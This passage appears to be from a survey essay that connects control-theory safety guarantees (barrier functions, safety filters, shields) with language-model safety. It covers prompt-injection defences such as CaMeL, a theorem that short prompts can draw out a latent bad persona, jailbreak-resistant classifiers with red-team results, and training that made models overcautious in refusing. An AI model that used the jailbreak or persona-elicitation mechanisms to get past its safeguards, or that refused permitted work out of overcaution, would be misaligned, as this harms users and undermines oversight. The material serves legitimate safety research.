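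*Deep learning from a control vantage point* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues, October 2026), a review article for control engineers, repeated the result. Three of its four authors had proved the original theorem. The review also reports that, in such models, the vectors of all tokens tend to converge to the same point as depth increases. In the version of attention that most language models use, the first token determines that point, which fits the idea of steering through it. But this convergence happens only at great depth, long after a model that writes sensible text has stopped. When the researchers fed a sentence through GPT-2 XL four times in a row, the output was the word "The" over and over.

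### What "almost every" leaves out

*Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, October 2026) extends the theorem and points out a limit to it. The original proof fixes a state and shows that almost all weights work for that state. But the weights that fail may be different for each state, and a model passes through a great many states. As an analogy, for any fixed number y, almost every number w differs from y, but no w differs from every y. Likewise, every model could have states at which the controller loses its influence.

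The corollary of Silvestre and colleagues requires the matrix to be invertible throughout a region, but their proof establishes this only one state at a time. Singh and colleagues therefore assume invertibility throughout the region, and anyone relying on the guarantee must first check that this holds for the actual weights. They also exclude states where the classifier's score is locally flat, including the least toxic states, where the score is at its minimum.

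Singh and colleagues' main addition is a safety margin. A CBF lets h come arbitrarily close to zero, so a small error can push the system over the boundary. They add a penalty that grows without limit as h falls towards a chosen margin ε. If a run starts above ε and h is not falling too fast, h stays at or above its starting value or a target level, whichever is lower. The margin can also absorb a known error in the classifier. The proof requires a smooth classifier, and many real ones are not smooth. If a smooth substitute is always within 0.04 of the original classifier and the filter keeps a margin of 0.1, the original still has a margin of at least 0.06.

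The test used a transformer small enough for every assumption to be verified, with one attention head and two tokens, each a point on a circle. The margin was 0.1 and the target level was 0.3.

| | CBF | With margin |
|---|---|---|
| Median closest approach to h = 0 | 0.080 | 0.340 |
| Runs that crossed h = 0, undisturbed | 0% | 0% |
| Runs that crossed h = 0, disturbance of 0.1 | 55% | 18% |
| Runs that crossed h = 0, disturbance of 0.2 | 78% | 65% |
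| Average control effort | 0.43 | 24.2 |

The margin protected against small disturbances but gave much less protection against larger ones, and it required about 56 times the effort. Even without disturbances, 1.3% of runs fell below the margin of 0.1, which the theorem rules out. The theorem assumes that the controller adjusts its input continuously, but the simulation updated it at intervals. Singh and colleagues consider this difference a plausible cause but did not test it with shorter intervals.

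A real transformer has a fixed number of separate layers, so its controller couldn't adjust the input continuously either. Singh and colleagues make no claims about deployed language models, and they leave it to future work to run the filter on a pretrained model, even one as old as GPT-2.

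## Which premises text breaks and acting agents can restore

The worst-case proof for the car had five premises: a measurable state, known dynamics, a failure set defined in terms of the state, enough control authority and bounded disturbances. A chat model satisfies some of these more exactly than any car does, but only when the proof is about text and not the people who read it.

### The text and its reader

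The software that runs a chat model has an exact record of the text so far, so it has no sensor error to account for. It also knows the dynamics, because each step only appends a token. But most harm happens outside the text. Bajcsy and Fisac therefore divide the state into the outside world, the AI's internal representation of the interaction, and the user's beliefs and intentions. Neither the AI nor the user can observe all three. In one of their examples, a chatbot makes a subtly racist remark and can't readily detect its effect on the reader.

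They define failure by what the system can infer. The *inferred failure set* contains every internal state in which the AI assesses that the interaction may have violated one of the user's critical needs. The software can read its own internal state, so the state is measurable again. But a chatbot that never inferred harm would stay out of this set even while harming the user, so a proof about inferred failures protects the user only if every real failure is also an inferred one.

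The dynamics raise a similar problem. After each reply, a person writes the next part of the text, and no known rule predicts what that person will write. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) suggests specifying a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the system to be safe under every behaviour in the set. The proof for the car dealt with brakes of uncertain strength in the same way. The designer still has to choose which behaviours to include, but no longer has to predict which one the user will follow.

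### Whatever a user types

In a conversation, the disturbance is the user's next message. A finite context window bounds this disturbance only by length, so the possible messages still include every jailbreak that fits in the window.

Bajcsy and Fisac let the designer choose a narrower set of user actions, called a *predictive action bound*, which could exclude, for example, knowingly harmful actions. Their theorem about safety filters assumes that a monitor correctly predicts whether a fallback policy could still keep the system out of inferred failure, and that the interaction starts in a state the monitor accepts. Under these assumptions, they prove that a filter that replaces every rejected action avoids inferred failure forever, whatever the underlying model proposes and whatever the user does within the bound.

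This is an "always" guarantee, and its bound works like the operational design domain of a self-driving car. Such a guarantee may suit a shopping assistant whose customers want the assistant to work. Against jailbreaks, the designer has no good choice of bound. If the bound is narrow, the theorem doesn't cover the attacker, and if it includes every message, the monitor has to be right about every possible text. Bajcsy and Fisac expect learned models to limit the field to statistical assurances for the foreseeable future.

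### Harm as a number

Text breaks the premise about the failure set most severely. For the car, failure is a distance below zero. Dalrymple and colleagues consider how to specify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts, so the specification would need a very detailed model of the world. A rule against advice that the AI *believes* to be harmful would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. People also disagree about borderline cases. In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) define a meaning as a set of sentences that a trained classifier treats as equivalent, and they concede that this definition is shaky when half the annotators call a sentence toxic and half don't.

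The best reply is to leave a safety margin. Singh and colleagues use one to replace a classifier with a smoother approximation, and the same argument would work for harm itself. Let H(y) be the true harm of a text y, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let S(y) be a learned score that is never wrong by more than η. If a filter keeps the score at least m below the limit γ, then

H(y) ≤ S(y) + η ≤ γ − m + η

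This is below γ whenever m is greater than η, so the score can be imperfect as long as its error has a known bound.

Testing can't establish that bound. Test accuracy is an average over a sample, while η is a maximum over every text that could occur, and GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens. A score could be right on a million of them and wrong by 0.9 on another. Accuracy on one text also doesn't guarantee accuracy on a similar one, because adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning. Smoothness can justify that kind of inference for physical quantities: a distance sensor that is accurate at 10 m and 11 m is probably accurate at 10.5 m. Attackers also search for texts on which the score is wrong, and any training process that optimises against the score pushes the model towards such texts. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the effect of training as Goodhart's law, the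 tendency of a measure to become less reliable once it is used as a target.

Disagreement between people sets a minimum for η. If two reasonable readers rate the harm of a reply at 0.2 and 0.6, any single score is wrong by at least 0.2 according to one of them, so the margin has to exceed 0.2 to satisfy both.

A designer can make the error zero by defining harm as whatever the classifier measures, but the guarantee then, like CBF-LLM's, doesn't cover harmful text that the classifier misses.

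### Two controllers in one conversation

A chat model seems to meet the premise of control authority easily, because it can end its reply at any token, whereas a moving car can't stop instantly. If stopping never hurts anyone, every harmless text is a safe state, and none is bound to become harmful in the way that the car 30 m from the wall is bound to hit it. But stopping makes the model less useful, as with the robot that stays safe by never moving. The assumption that stopping is harmless also fails when somebody needs an answer, for instance if the model stops halfway through first-aid instructions.

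The user has control authority too. Soatto and colleagues, who include a co-author of the barrier theorem for transformers, treat a conversation as a system that the user steers. Its state is a window of the most recent tokens, and the model and the user take turns adding to it. The end of the window is *controllable* if, for any starting text and any target, some finite series of user inputs makes the end of the window match the target.

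Suppose each turn is a single token and the user wants the text to end with a particular pair of tokens, the first from the model and the second from the user. The user can write the second token directly but has to find an earlier message that makes the model reply with the first. The user can reach every such pair only if every token is the model's reply to some context. The user is guaranteed to be able to if, with the rest of the text fixed, changing the user's latest token produces every possible reply exactly once.

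That sufficient condition is extremely strong. If two user tokens get the same reply, too few tokens remain to produce all the other replies, so at least one reply is out of reach. To avoid this problem, Soatto and colleagues group sentences with the same meaning and postulate that a well-trained model maps meanings to meanings one-to-one. They call this postulate the "most fragile element" of their analysis and say that nobody can currently test it at the necessary scale. Their experiments instead test whether language models can judge complete sentences. The paper therefore gives conditions under which a user could steer a model anywhere, but doesn't show that any real model meets them.

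The designer can steer back, for example with hidden instructions. Soatto and colleagues set this up as a contest in which the designer tries to delay toxic text as long as possible while changing the replies as little as possible. They don't expect a tractable solution for current models without simplifying assumptions. They also argue that keeping toxic text out of training can backfire, because a model that has seen less of it is worse at recognising it.

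Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, reach a more specific result by using probability. They write the model's distribution over text as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

P = αP₋ + (1−α)P₊

The weight α of the bad part may be tiny. A prompt typical of the bad part then acts as evidence for it, by the ordinary rule for updating probabilities. If each sentence raises the log-odds of the bad part by at least β on average, the bad part dominates after about ln(1/α)/β sentences. In the theorem, behaviour has a score from −1 to +1, and the bad part's average score is at most some negative number γ after any prompt. There is then a prompt of length

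( ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4 ) / β

sentences that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. With α at one in 485 million, β = 10 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 2.4, so three sentences are enough. These values of α and β are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models.

Common defences mean an attack needs a longer prompt, but they don't prevent it. Choosing the best of n responses adds ln(n)/β sentences to the required prompt, or 0.3 sentences for n = 20 in this example. Under further assumptions, a protective instruction at the start of the conversation lengthens the required prompt roughly in proportion to the instruction's length.

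According to the abstract, the result covers any behaviour that has a finite probability, within this framework. But the framework also requires that the bad part stay bad after every prompt, and that its weight not shrink to zero as the text gets longer. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of writing a bad sentence each time, independently of everything before it. Bad behaviour then has a finite probability, but no prompt can make it more likely. The theorem doesn't apply to this model, because the probability of an unbroken run of bad sentences falls towards zero as the run gets longer. It applies to models that contain something like a persistent bad persona.

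Nobody can extract such a persona from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat to be disagreeable and used the copy's sentences as prompts for the original. The original turned disagreeable after about three sentences, close to what the fitted formula predicted, and a protective instruction delayed the change by about one sentence. A second behaviour, hostility to immigration, gave similar results. These results support the proposed mechanism, though they come from one family of models from 2023.

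The theorem covers a model with fixed weights, alone or with best-of-n selection. It does not address whether a separate filter could block the output. But if a model contains such a persona, training that only makes the persona rarer can't support a guarantee for every prompt.

### Failure measured in outcomes

The failure set is again easy to define once a language model acts on something measurable. For ReGuard, Pandya and colleagues' guardrail for such agents, failure means hitting an obstacle or leaving the road in a driving task, and exceeding the budget in a shopping task. The same words can therefore be safe in one situation and unsafe in another, and nobody has to judge whether they sound harmful.

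ReGuard is a fine-tuned version of the small language model Llama-3.2-1B. It reads a written description of the situation and estimates, for each action the agent might take, the smallest margin from failure the system would later have if ReGuard took over after that action. If the estimate is positive, the action goes through. Otherwise ReGuard substitutes its own action. Training uses the discounted recursion that Fisac and colleagues developed for robots, with the true margins supplied by a simulator. Unlike BRT-Align, ReGuard also learns how to recover.

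In the driving simulation, the model steers left, right or straight ahead through a field of obstacles. In the first test, each guardrail did all the steering. The best possible comparison was a filter trained the same way but given the car's true position and heading instead of a written description.

| Steering policy | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that sees the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
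| One-step training, labels from the true-state filter | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| One-step training, labels from an AI judge | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal thinking, not fine-tuned | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o, not fine-tuned | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard came fairly close to the filter with perfect information. The two one-step methods differed only in the source of their labels, so the AI judge did poorly mostly because it could not predict crashes. ReGuard has a similar weakness. Its monitor flagged only 56% of the actions after which its own recovery policy failed, so its estimated safe set included states from which it would crash.

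Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard as a filter over three other driving models, without retraining it for each one. It gave the highest success rate with all three. For comparison, they retrained LlamaGuard, a safety classifier, to predict whether the next action would cause a crash, and the simulation ended whenever it predicted one. This led to the fewest failures but no more successes than the driving models achieved alone, and ending the simulation isn't an option for a real car. Adding a recovery policy barely helped, because the classifier predicted only one step ahead and often detected a crash only when it was already unavoidable.

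In a further experiment, closer to a chatbot's situation, the model could only advise a simulated human driver, played by another language model. Its prompt already contained the correct steering action, so the experiment tested how well it could persuade. As a filter, ReGuard raised the driver's success rate from 44.9% to 64.2%. When the driver would follow only advice that seemed urgent, ReGuard stressed the danger and put the safe action in capitals, and success rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. Knowing the safe action doesn't make up for an adviser's indirect control authority, and more than half of those runs still failed.

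In the shopping task, an agent could remove at most five items to bring a cart under $50. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight starting carts. ReGuard's base model succeeded with five without ReGuard's training, but a difference of two carts is weak evidence that the training helped.

None of these results is a guarantee. ReGuard's information about the dynamics is only as accurate as its simulator, and Pandya and colleagues say that many tasks still lack reliable simulators. The shopping task doesn't need a learned filter, though, because a few lines of ordinary code could remove the five most expensive items, and a programmer could prove that this leaves the lowest possible total.

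### Proofs about formally defined objects

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) generalises this kind of exact calculation. The method starts with a finite model of the environment and a safety rule in *temporal logic*, a language for statements about sequences of events. An algorithm finds every state from which some choice of actions can obey the rule forever, whatever the environment does. The answer is exact because the algorithm uses backward reachability over finitely many states. A *shield* then blocks or replaces any action that would leave this set of states.

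Suppose a 100-litre tank gains at most 2 litres a second while its valve is open, and the valve has to stay open for at least three seconds at a time. A shield, which blocks unsafe actions, must forbid opening the valve when the tank holds more than 94 litres. An agent can then learn by trial and error without making the tank overflow. The proof that the tank won't overflow depends on the model of the tank, so it would fail if water could flow in faster than the model assumes. Each yes-or-no variable added to the model also doubles the number of states.

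For larger physical systems, engineers can leave the fast control to a controller that already has a proof and let a language model choose only its settings. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, treat the language model's mistakes as a disturbance. If the model's setting is wrong by δ, and the controller's output changes by at most L for each unit of change in the setting, the disturbance is at most L×δ. For example, if the model's target speed is wrong by 2 m/s, and the controller's acceleration changes by at most 0.5 m/s² for each m/s of target speed, the disturbance is at most 1 m/s². A proof that tolerates a disturbance of that size still holds.

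Du and Chan bound the model's error only in probability, and they call the result a design template rather than a theorem. Software could impose a firm bound by rejecting settings outside a fixed range. Even so, Du and Chan identify the widespread lack of stability proofs as the field's central open problem.

*Grammar-constrained decoding* gives an exact guarantee about the form of a text. The developer supplies a formal grammar, such as the rules for a data file. At each step, software assigns zero probability to every token that couldn't lead to a valid text. Every completed output is therefore valid, whatever the user typed, but an output that hits the length limit first may be incomplete. The guarantee doesn't cover content, so a valid payment order can still name the wrong recipient.

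The constraint can change what the model says as well as how it is formatted. Suppose a model starts its answer with "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time, and the grammar requires a full stop next. Without the grammar, the model would write a full stop after "yes" only 1% of the time, because it usually adds a condition, and after "no" 90% of the time. Among unconstrained answers that fit the grammar, "no" is therefore ten times as common as "yes", but the constrained model still answers "yes" 90% of the time. The theorem that CBF-LLM's filter makes the smallest possible change applies to each token separately, so it doesn't rule out this shift toward "yes".

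Guarantees about actions can be more useful. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an agent will read. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, defends against this by separating planning from reading. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. One language model sees only the user's trusted request and writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python.
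2. A second language model, which can't use any tools, extracts information from untrusted text.
3. An interpreter runs the plan and labels each value with its sources and with who may read it.
4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks these labels against security policies and allows or denies the call.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's address in a chat channel and send him a message. An attacker who writes in the channel can't add a step to the plan, because the planning model never sees the channel. The attacker could still supply a false address, but a policy that forbids sending to an address from an untrusted source would block the message.

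In this design, all five premises are close to true. The state consists of the plan, its variables and their labels, and the interpreter defines how they change. Failure is a forbidden tool call, and the interpreter has the authority to block it. The attacker's text is the disturbance, and it needs no bound, because no text can alter the plan or remove a label. The proof requires a correct interpreter, correct labels and policies that cover the real dangers. It doesn't cover a malicious user, whose request counts as trusted, or false information, such as the wrong time for a meeting, that passes through a permitted call.

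Using Python also weakens the guarantee. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that features such as dynamic typing and exceptions make it hard to prove strong claims about where information can flow, and recommends a simpler language built for security.

CaMeL checks each tool call as it happens, so it can't naturally express a rule about a whole task. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that must resolve or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes. Their extension, CaMeLoT, converts the plan into a finite set of states and uses a *model checker*, a program that examines every possible path, before any tool runs. One of its policies is

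AG( send_money → not (recipient_tainted or amount_tainted) )

AG means "in every state on every path". A value is *tainted* if untrusted text may have influenced it. If a plan breaks a rule, the checker returns a path on which the rule is broken, and the planning model tries to repair the plan.

The checker treats each loop as if it could run any number of times. This can make it reject safe plans, but it doesn't make it miss violations. A language model can also translate written requirements into formulas. If it mistranslates one, a proof that the formula holds would be correct but wouldn't show that the written requirement is met.

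### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, want guarantees of this kind for advanced AI in general. Their proposal, *guaranteed safe AI*, has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, including what is uncertain. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it fails to. In control theory terms, the world model contains the state, dynamics and disturbances, and the specification defines the failure set. The AI can remain a black box if the verifier checks its outputs.

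"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks possible versions of three components: the world model, the specification and the verifier. World models range from none at all to formally verified abstractions of the laws of physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to a complete encoding of everything people might want. Ordinary testing ranks near the bottom for verifiers because testers can miss serious failures.

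The verifier may be the easiest component to obtain. Finding a proof can be very hard, but a few hundred lines of code can check one, so people can accept a proof from an AI they don't trust. Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to take over much of the proof search. Even with a better prover, somebody still has to supply the right world model and specification.

Andrew Dickson criticised such proposals in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argued that proofs apply to symbolic models, not to the physical world, and that nobody can collect data detailed enough to model something like human biology accurately.

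Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered a similar objection, that the world is too complex to model. One of their three points is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong at each step, a proof covering 1,000 steps gives about 90% confidence. This calculation only helps if somebody can justify the error rate, which is as hard to establish for rare events as the maximum error of a harm score.

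Their second point is that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would show that accurate world models are possible. But a planner needs only one working plan and can correct its mistakes as it goes, while a proof has to cover everything that might happen. People might also be unable to audit the AI's own model. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that models of human behaviour may have to trade accuracy against interpretability.

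The third point is the strongest. Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and outside experts can challenge them.

Some of their narrower examples need far less modelling, such as computers that provably reject logins without the right credentials, or DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. A synthesiser could check each order against a list of forbidden sequences, although a customer might still order fragments and join them elsewhere. Proving that a new sequence is harmless would be much harder, because its effect on people depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone.

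## What the large AI companies use instead

OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have published parts of their methods for balancing helpfulness and harm in their chatbots. These papers and policies describe fixed reward formulas, written principles and classifiers that can cut off a response. None reports using a constrained MDP, a Lagrange multiplier, a reachable set or a barrier function in a deployed model.

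### From one reward model to two

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues trained InstructGPT with the basic form of RLHF (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). They used a single reward model, with no separate measure of harm and no limit on it. Two of the paper's 20 authors had worked on related tools, Alex Ray on Safety Gym and John Schulman on trust regions.

When prompts asked for respectful language, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, the model it started from. The researchers measured this reduction after training, whereas a cost constraint would have required them to choose a target beforehand.

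In 2023, a few months before Safe RLHF, Meta separated the two qualities. For *Llama 2* (2023), labellers compared responses for helpfulness and for safety under different guidelines, and Meta trained a reward model for each. A fixed rule then determined which score counted:

R(x,y) = R_safety(x,y) if the prompt x has a safety tag or R_safety(x,y) < 0.15

R(x,y) = R_helpful(x,y) otherwise

The safety and helpfulness scores both run from 0 to 1. Meta ignored the helpfulness score on prompts it had tagged as ones that might elicit unsafe responses. On all other prompts, it used the safety score only when that score fell below 0.15.

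This switch has odd effects near the threshold. Suppose a response to an untagged prompt has a helpfulness score of 0.9. Its reward is 0.9 if its safety score is 0.16, but 0.14 if its safety score is 0.14. A perfectly safe response with a helpfulness score of 0.05 gets a reward of only 0.05, which is less than the 0.14 for the response that fell below the safety threshold.

On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses below the threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe responses. If the same rates held during training, 45% of unsafe responses to untagged prompts would have earned their full helpfulness reward.

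Llama 2's training used one idea from control theory, the KL penalty. The penalty's weight, β, was fixed at 0.01 for the smaller models and 0.005 for the larger ones.

### Rules inside the reward

Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022, applies limits through the feedback used in training. A language model judges responses against written principles, and developers use its judgments as training data. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) objects that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the judging model to decide what harm is.

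Their own method, developed at OpenAI, breaks a policy into narrow yes-or-no statements about a response, such as whether it contains a short apology or criticises the user. A grader model estimates the probability that each statement is true. These probabilities, and others calculated from them, are the features φᵢ in the total reward:

R_total = R_helpful + Σᵢ wᵢφᵢ

To choose the weights w, the researchers generate responses whose correct ranking follows from the policy. For a request that the model should refuse, a polite refusal ranks above a judgmental one, and both rank above a response containing the forbidden content. The researchers then fit the weights so that the total reward reproduces this ranking.

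The weights act like Lagrange multipliers that stay fixed while the language model trains. Because the researchers choose them to rank responses correctly on each prompt, harmless answers about cooking can't offset harmful answers about weapons, as they could under a limit on average harm. But the weights don't hold harm to any particular rate.

Mu and colleagues rated models with an F1 score that combines safety and usefulness, so needless refusals lower it. Their method scored 97.1, compared with 95.8 for training for helpfulness alone and 91.7 for ordinary human feedback on safety. The safety feedback probably scored lowest because it made the model overcautious. The results also depend on the grader. The largest grader judged 93.6% of statements correctly and the smallest 43.8%.

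### Helpfulness multiplied by safety

OpenAI changed its safety training again for GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) proposes moving away from training models either to comply fully or to refuse. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, gave detailed instructions for igniting a firework compound when the prompt read like an engineering exercise, but refused a more suspicious-sounding request for the same information.

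The new training judges the response instead of the user's apparent intent. One model scores its helpfulness h and another its safety s, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is

r = h·s

Offering a safe alternative also counts as helpful. The formula allows some trade-offs, although Yuan and colleagues' stated aim of maximising helpfulness "while strictly adhering to safety-policy constraints" sounds like a constrained problem. These invented scores illustrate the trade-offs.

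| Response | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer, severe violation | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full answer, borderline violation | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| General answer, no violation | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Useless refusal | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The borderline violation beats the safe general answer, and a severe violation scores no worse than a useless refusal.

Since h·s = h − h(1−s), the formula subtracts a penalty from the response's helpfulness h, equal to the safety shortfall 1−s weighted by h. Unlike a Lagrange multiplier, this weight varies from one response to the next and doesn't adjust to meet a limit. As in ordinary RLHF, rare severe violations barely lower the average reward.

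Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts sampled from ChatGPT. In a controlled comparison where only the safety training differed, it produced safer responses than refusal training to *dual-use* prompts, which could serve legitimate or harmful ends, and about equally safe responses to openly malicious prompts. They also report that the method made the remaining failures less severe and the models more helpful. This is good evidence against all-or-nothing refusals, but the experiment did not include a constrained method.

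### The Model Spec and Claude's constitution

The companies also write down how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's version as a "formal framework for model behavior", but "formal" here means official, like a staff code, rather than mathematical. Apart from an overview, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) consists of instructions to the model in ordinary language.

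OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) reorganises these instructions around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering foreseeable consequences. The boundaries resemble constraints and the consequences resemble terms in an objective, but OpenAI quantifies neither.

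A chain of command settles conflicts between instructions by giving priority to the higher-level one, however much the user wants something else. Under a finite multiplier, by contrast, enough extra helpfulness can outweigh any fixed amount of harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that OpenAI left its red lines unchanged but moved the principle about controlling side effects from the highest level to the user level. Users can explicitly override principles at that level, so this one is now a default rather than a constraint.

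Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) mostly favours cultivated judgment over clear rules and decision procedures. In its announcement, Anthropic says that rules can make behaviour more predictable and easier to test, but that models may apply them badly in situations nobody anticipated. It therefore reserves "hard constraints" for a few high-stakes behaviours. For example, Claude should never provide meaningful assistance with a bioweapons attack (Fortune, 2026).

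In control-theoretic terms, a hard constraint describes a failure set that the model must always avoid. This is a specification, and a guarantee would also require a way to show that the model meets it. The news site The Decoder reports that Anthropic uses the constitution to create synthetic training data. Training on such data can make a forbidden response very unlikely, but it doesn't prove that the response will never occur. OpenAI acknowledges a similar gap in a caveat quoted in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), from the German news site KIberblick, which says that production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

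### Classifiers as partial safety filters

The closest equivalent to a safety filter in these documents is a classifier that watches a conversation and blocks dangerous material. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe one that Anthropic built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. It covers information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and works in three stages:

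1. At each token, a *linear probe* computes a weighted sum of the model's hidden states across all layers. The software averages this score over recent tokens, so one odd token doesn't trigger an alarm.
2. If the score is high enough, the conversation goes to a second classifier, a fine-tuned version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. This happened with about 5.5% of traffic.
3. The software combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the second classifier. If the result is too high, it blocks the rest of the response.

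The probe adds almost no computation because it uses hidden states that the language model has already produced. Cunningham and colleagues compared the finished system with three earlier designs. *Red-teamers*, people the company pays to attack its defences, tried to get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

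| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly uses less compute, but the gain in robustness is less certain because the estimate is based on one vulnerability. If the final system had been as easy to break as the first, testers would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

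The final system refused 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000, during a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. That figure includes justified refusals, so the rate of mistaken refusals can't be higher. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with 0.38% for the original system, which Sharma and colleagues described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). But the earlier figure came from 5,000 conversations, so it represents only about 19 extra refusals. Most of the improvement seems to predate the new design, since separate input and output classifiers already had a refusal rate of just 0.073% in the table.

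Like a safety filter for a robot, this system intervenes only when it detects danger. But it has no value function to predict whether failure is still avoidable, and its training discourages such prediction. If an exchange starts harmlessly and becomes harmful later, the loss function allows the probe to classify the opening as harmless. In the car example, the alarm would sound when the car reaches the wall rather than when it still has just enough room to stop.

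A late alarm does less damage in a chat, because software can stop the text at any token, though the user may already have read part of a harmful answer. A late alarm would matter more for an agent, because the agent's last action may be impossible to undo.

The classifier also has no recovery action beyond stopping the response. OpenAI's safe-completion training teaches a model to offer alternatives, but this makes recovery part of the policy, so it can fail along with the policy's other learned behavior.

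The system also has no proof. Cunningham and colleagues write that "no defenses are perfectly robust". Nobody in the paid programme found a *universal jailbreak* (a single attack that worked on all eight questions) against either two-stage system. But expert red-teamers outside the programme found some against the version without the probe, using automated tools and substantial effort.

A constrained MDP fixes a limit on harm and then maximises helpfulness. In several of their experiments, Cunningham and colleagues did the reverse when choosing their classifier's threshold. They fixed the refusal rate at 0.1% on WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and then measured how many attacks got through.

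OpenAI also screens in two steps. Cunningham and colleagues quote its description of a fast classifier that checks whether content concerns biology, followed by a classifier that uses more compute. They suggest that future systems could feed classifier signals directly into token sampling, as CBF-LLM does on a small scale.

### Why the companies might avoid constraints

The evidence that these companies don't use constrained training comes from the following documents:

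- OpenAI's papers on InstructGPT, rule-based rewards and safe-completions, its Model Spec of October 2025, and its posts about the Spec from March and October 2026
- Meta's paper on Llama 2
- Anthropic's constitution and its two papers on Constitutional Classifiers

The list includes nothing from Google, and companies don't publish everything they do, so unpublished uses remain possible.

These documents explain the developers' choices but give no reason for rejecting constrained training. Mu and colleagues say human safety labels are expensive, go out of date and reflect the labellers' own assumptions. For example, some labellers preferred responses that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not help people elsewhere. Yuan and colleagues object to refusals based on how a request sounds. Anthropic compares Claude to an experienced professional who uses judgment instead of a rigid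 checklist, and OpenAI now says models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

These are arguments against certain kinds of labels and rules, but not against a limit on cost itself, because the same AI graders could supply the cost. Other explanations therefore have to be inferred.

OpenAI, at least, is unlikely to have chosen other methods because it didn't know about constrained reinforcement learning. Joshua Achiam helped invent CPO and co-wrote both the Safety Gym paper and the paper on rule-based rewards.

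Simplicity probably played a part, since a fixed formula works with any reinforcement learning algorithm and needs no second update rule. However, Huang and colleagues calculated their multiplier from samples before training began, so it stayed fixed during training, much like the weights in OpenAI's weighted sum.

Instability is a more serious concern. Ji and colleagues had to cap their multiplier to stop models from collapsing, and a failed run costs far more at a large company than at a university. But none of the companies reports in its documents that it tried a multiplier and ran into this problem.

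The evidence that constrained training helps may also have been too weak to persuade anyone. Nearly all the experiments used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, while the largest InstructGPT model had 175 billion in 2022. Most of the experiments relied on learned judges, and in the LARA experiments the benefit of a higher multiplier nearly disappeared when the judge changed.

The most convincing explanation is that a limit on average harm doesn't match what the companies want. For requests about bioweapons, they want no harmful answers, and no finite multiplier achieves that. For most other requests, the acceptable answer depends on the details, and a learned cost has no natural unit for setting a limit.

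The companies still have to decide how heavily to weigh safety, and they appear to do it by hand. Mu and colleagues describe an outer loop in which researchers evaluate the combined reward and may then change how they fit the weights. A Lagrange multiplier automates a similar adjustment, but researchers would have to state in advance how much harm they would accept.

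## How rarely the two fields cite each other, and why

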